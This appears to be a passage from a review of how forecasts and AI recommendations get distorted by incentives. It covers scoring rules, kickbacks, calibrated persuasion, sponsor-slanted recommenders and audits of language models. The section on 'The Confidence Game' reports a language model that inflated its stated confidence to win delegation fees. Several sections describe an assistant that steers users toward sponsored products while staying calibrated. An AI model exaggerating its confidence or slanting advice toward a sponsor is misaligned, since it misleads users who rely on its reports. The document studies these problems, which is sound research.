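The log score limits exaggeration near 0 and 1, where its penalties grow steeply, but doesn't eliminate it anywhere in between. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) gives a general formula in which the distortion equals the outside payment for a slightly higher forecast divided by the curvature of the scoring rule at that point.

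Lovén and Tarkoma note that a payment that rises linearly with the forecast destroys no information as long as reports stay strictly between 0% and 100%. A user who knew that *k* was 0.2 could subtract 0.1 from each Brier forecast. This correction would fail only for forecasts of 100%, which could stand for any true probability from 90% up.

### A forecaster who profits from the decision

Payments that depend on a decision do more damage. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who must decide, based on the chance of rain, whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the ceremony moves there.

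Suppose the mayor moves indoors when the forecast is 50% or more, and the kickback is worth 0.04 on the scale of the Brier score. Exaggerating by 20 percentage points worsens the forecaster's Brier score by 0.2², or 0.04, on average. She will therefore announce 50% whenever she believes the chance of rain is between 30% and 50%. The mayor can't correct this by subtracting a fixed amount, because he can't tell from a forecast of 50% where in that range the real chance lies.

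Boutilier proposes adjusting the forecaster's pay to cancel her stake in the decision, for instance by deducting 0.04 whenever the ceremony moves indoors, so that she does best by being honest. This requires the mayor to know what the kickback is worth, but Boutilier also works out limits on her exaggeration and the resulting harm when the mayor knows its value only roughly.

Lovén and Tarkoma keep the payment unchanged and change the decision rule. If the mayor wants to move indoors only when the real chance is at least 50%, he can announce that he will move only if the forecast is at least 70%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 50% or more gains by announcing at least 70%, while one who believes it is 40% would have to exaggerate by 30 points and lose 0.09 to gain 0.04. Forecasts between 50% and 70% disappear, so the forecaster is badly calibrated, but the mayor makes the right decision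 every time.

This remedy also requires knowing how large the kickback is. If it were worth 0.09, the forecaster would announce 70% when the real chance was 40%. Cain's estimators had the same difficulty with their advisers.

### Perfect calibration with a stake

Forecasts can also serve the forecaster's interest without any calibration error. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert whose audience follows her forecasts as long as they pass a calibration test on past data. In their example, it rains on five of ten days. Truthful forecasts of 80% and 20% pass because it rains on four of the five days given 80% and one of the five given 20%. Vaguer forecasts of 60% and 40% also match the frequencies exactly. Extreme forecasts of 100% and 0% fail because they are wrong on two days.

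Ranking the forecasts by Brier score gives a different order, with the truthful ones at 0.16, the extreme ones at 0.20 and the vague ones at 0.24. The extreme forecasts are more informative than the vague ones, even though they fail the calibration test and the vague ones pass it.

Jain and Perchet prove that, over the long run, an expert who must stay calibrated can give good and bad cases the same forecast, as long as it matches their average. A shop could profit from this with the four kinds of item. Suppose a satisfactory item is worth $10 to a shopper, an unsatisfactory one is worth nothing, and every item costs $6. She then buys when the forecast chance of a satisfactory item is at least 60%.

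| Forecasts | Average gap between forecast and outcome | Brier score | Items sold per 100 offered | Shopper's gain per item offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 0 | 0.20 | 50 | $0.50 |
| All ten points too high | 10 points | 0.21 | 50 | $0.50 |
| 20% for the worst kind, 60% for the rest | 0 | 0.22 | 75 | $0 |
| 60% for everything | 10 points | 0.26 | 100 | −$1.00 |

If the shop gives the top three kinds of item the same forecast, it sells 50% more items and takes the shopper's whole gain, yet its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If it does this only for sponsored items, checking calibration within subgroups won't reveal it either. An auditor could notice that the sponsored forecasts have less resolution than the others, but sponsored products might just be harder to predict.

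The shopper still has a reason to insist on calibration. Jain and Perchet show that someone who follows calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as she would by always taking the same action. In the third row she breaks even, as she would if she never bought anything, but in the last row she loses money.

The second and last rows have the same average gap, but only one changes what the shopper buys. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, ask how a self-interested designer would best use a small permitted average error. When the designer's payoff depends only on the forecast and the user's response to it, the best strategy is to overstate high forecasts, understate low ones, and stay calibrated in the middle. A rule that allows "no more than ten points of error on average" therefore limits how much a company can distort its forecasts but lets it choose which ones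 to distort. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) covers a related problem with several users and a sender who has to learn from examples.

These models assume that users take forecasts at face value. The experiments in earlier sections suggest that some people do and others discount them heavily, so the models are a more reliable guide to what a company could attempt than to what it would achieve.

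### A language model paid for winning work

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tests whether a language model exaggerates its confidence when it profits from doing so. In the game, a user can do a task herself or delegate it to an AI agent at a lower cost. The agent states high or low confidence and earns a fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails. She learns how well it did only if she delegates.

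Fully honest reporting provably can't last in the two-round version of the game. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a high report. The agent could then bluff without hurting its reputation, so it would have an incentive to do so.

The researchers gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it was likely to complete and on 56% of those it was likely to fail. If it were likely to complete half of all tasks, about 64% of its high-confidence reports would be for those tasks, compared with 100% for an honest agent.

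The model still bluffed less than the theory predicts, doing so 72% of the time in situations where the only equilibrium was to bluff every time. Its stated expectations explain some of this gap, because it estimated on average a 68% chance that the user would accept a high report when she was certain to accept it.

On real multiple-choice mathematics questions, the model had to estimate its own chances of being right. When asked directly, it stated an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. In the game, that gap widened to 19 points. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers also fell from 28.5 points to 13.9, so users could not recover the original information by subtracting a constant. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%, 87% were correct outside the game and 74% within it.

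Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who trusts an agent that behaves this way would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest one. If she knew exactly how the agent exaggerated, she would recover only 29% of that loss, because the rest comes from information that the reports no longer contain. These results are limited because the researchers tested one language model and simulated perfectly rational users, whereas real users might reject more or fewer of the agent's offers.

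### Forecasts of the wrong thing

A scoring rule measures how accurately a system forecasts whichever outcome the auditor chooses to score. Suppose a video site forecasts clicks on four kinds of video, which get clicks with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. In an extreme case of clickbait, those same videos satisfy viewers with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

Honest forecasts have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.20 when scored against clicks. The same forecasts get 0.40 when scored against satisfaction, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for everything. A viewer who reads "80% match" as the chance that she will like a video is badly misled, even though the number would pass an audit against clicks.

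Satisfaction surveys would reveal the problem, and recalibrating against them would fix these forecasts completely, because the four kinds of video have different click rates. In practice, however, two videos with the same click rate may differ greatly in how much people enjoy them, and then no adjustment to the click forecast can separate them.

### Honest forecasts and a slanted choice

A recommender can forecast satisfaction accurately and still recommend the wrong product. Suppose an assistant knows that one laptop has an 80% chance of satisfying the user, but it recommends a sponsored laptop, honestly forecasts a 60% chance of satisfaction, and doesn't mention the better one. Everything it stated is correct, and its forecasts will pass any calibration test, including tests within subgroups.

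The Brier score doesn't reliably penalise an assistant for recommending a worse laptop and honestly forecasting how likely the buyer is to like it. An honest forecast of 60% scores 0.24 on average and an honest 80% scores 0.16, so in this case the worse recommendation gets the worse score. But an honest forecast of 20% also scores 0.16, so an assistant that recommended only terrible laptops and accurately forecast that people would dislike them would score as well as one that recommended the best.

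To measure the slant, an auditor has to compare the recommended product with the best one available. The user here is 20 percentage points less likely to be satisfied with the recommended product than with the best one. Schleef's lottery experiment allowed this comparison and found a loss, even though the odds shown on the screen were always correct.

### Measures of reliance that ignore direction

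Measures of reliance have a similar limitation. Researchers commonly count how often people give up a correct answer after wrong advice. Suppose 100 shoppers have each picked the product that suits them best, and a shopping aid then gives 20 of them wrong advice. The table compares three ways eight of those 20 might follow the advice.

| | Wrong advice towards the sponsor: followed | Wrong advice towards a rival: followed | Over-reliance | Net gain for the sponsor |
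|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in both directions | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0 sales |
| Errors only towards the sponsor | 8 of 20 | none given | 40% | 8 sales |
| Errors in both directions, shoppers favour the sponsor's brand | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 40% | 6 sales |

In every row, over-reliance is 40% and eight shoppers end up with a worse product. But the rows differ greatly in their effects on the sponsor and on competition between sellers. A lean can also come from the users, as in the last row, where the aid's errors are balanced but people accept the ones that suit their existing preference.

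The weight that people give to advice doesn't show which way the advice leans either. If an expert moves 44% of the way towards an aid's estimate, as the pathologists did on average, the weight is 44% whether the aid always overestimates or errs at random. Researchers need to report the direction of the advice alongside the weight. Some of the experiments described earlier recorded direction, including the study of biased advice on calling the police.

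### When overconfident advice helped

Calibrated advice does not always lead to the best decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately exaggerated an adviser's confidence and found that people did better.

Participants answered questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities a photograph showed. They marked their answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was the average response of earlier participants. It was right 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 64% to 73% for participants on their own.

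People made too little use of the advice. On paintings, for example, their accuracy rose from 64% to 76% in the first round of data, although the advice was right 90% of the time. The researchers trained a model to predict how people would respond to advice, then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would most improve people's final answers. The resulting adjustment kept the recommended answer but greatly increased the confidence shown with weak recommendations.

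In new experiments, the exaggerated advice improved accuracy on nearly all of the four tasks. Among British participants, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities compared with the original advice. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the British and American results.

Vodrahalli and colleagues call the original advice roughly calibrated because the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 7.4 points, but that measure ignores direction. Averages of many people's answers tend to be too cautious, so the advice's original confidence may have been too low, and some of the exaggeration may have corrected for that.

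The result also depends on the advice being more accurate than the people who receive it. If a clinician is right more often than her aid, exaggerating the aid's confidence would tend to make her decisions worse. The researchers exaggerated confidence in whichever answer the advice already favoured, so they did not push people towards one side. Their experiment therefore doesn't support a shop exaggerating only its sponsored recommendations. The researchers acknowledge that their method can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use.

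Their measure of reliance, the "activation rate", also does not show direction, so someone who became surer of her own answer counts the same as someone who abandoned it. The rate is the share of responses in which the person moved the marker by more than a small amount after seeing advice, and it ranged from 35% to 56% depending on the task.

### Probabilities that depend on the question

Auditors can look for a lean in a model's forecasts even when they don't know the right answers. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 language models about 60 everyday situations in two ways, such as the chance that a student passes an exam and the chance that she doesn't. They point out that the usual measures of calibration ignore the sign of errors, so a model with an average error of five points could be optimistic, pessimistic or neither. Their alternative is

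skew = *P*(success) − [100 − *P*(failure)]

with both probabilities in per cent. Fourteen models had a positive skew, from 4.2 to 16.6 points, which the researchers interpret as optimism. Two had a negative one: Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). When a question stated the true rate, the skew disappeared.

However, the formula equals *P*(success) + *P*(failure) − 100, so it measures whether the two answers add up to more than 100%, not whether the model is optimistic. A model that gave every student an 80% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing would have a skew of zero, however bad the students were. A model that answered 60% to both questions would have a skew of 20 points, although it exaggerated failure as much as success. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini is close to this second case, averaging about 57% for good outcomes and 56% for bad ones. The researchers' opening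 example, 70% for a start-up's success and 15% for its failure, has a skew of −15, which would count as pessimism under their formula.

Most of the models gave a higher probability to whichever outcome the question named, a systematic error that matters to users. A founder who asks GPT-5.4 how likely her business is to succeed would, on average, get an answer ten percentage points higher than if she asked how likely it is to fail and subtracted that answer from 100%. She can check for this by asking both questions. If the answers are 60% for success and 50% for failure, the two estimates of success are 60% and 50%, and she might settle on 55%. But even if the answers add up to 100%, they could both be wrong.

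Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, seems to affect the direction of the skew. The chat version had a lower skew than the base version in all five Qwen pairs the researchers compared, by 6 to 16 points, but a higher skew in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. The developers may not have intended either change. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism lowered its average estimate by 3.6 points, but this might be a general downward shift rather than a correction of the inconsistency.

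### Recommendations that nobody can check

Many recommendations have no outcome to score. If an assistant advises a company to open its next office in Lisbon instead of Porto, nobody will find out how the other choice would have gone. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose to test how well such a recommendation holds up when the question changes. They ask the model:

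1. the same question several times;
2. the same question with changes that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options;
3. more specific versions of the question;
4. broader or related versions.

A recommendation that changes in step 1 or 2 has no warrant. One that first changes in step 3 has conditional warrant, one that first changes in step 4 has basic warrant, and one that never changes has strong warrant. In a test on 100 choices between two options, people who judged the choices independently tended to agree more with recommendations that had stronger warrant. The association was positive for all seven models tested and statistically significant for six.

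The tests can expose random errors and sensitivity to wording, but they may hide a biased objective. An assistant instructed to promote one hotel chain would recommend it every time, regardless of order, for both business trips and holidays, and could earn the highest rating for that consistency. Vardi and Sedoc don't claim that their certificate detects this kind of bias, and they distinguish warrant from correctness. Agreement with human judges offers some protection, but less if the judges have seen the same advertising or used the same assistant.

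A small change to the second step would make it more useful for detecting bias towards sponsors. An auditor could swap the names of two hotels and leave their prices, locations and reviews unchanged. If the assistant still recommends the same name, it is favouring the brand. That could be reasonable when a brand's reputation carries information missing from the description. The auditor would therefore learn more by inventing two brands and telling the assistant that one of them is a sponsor.
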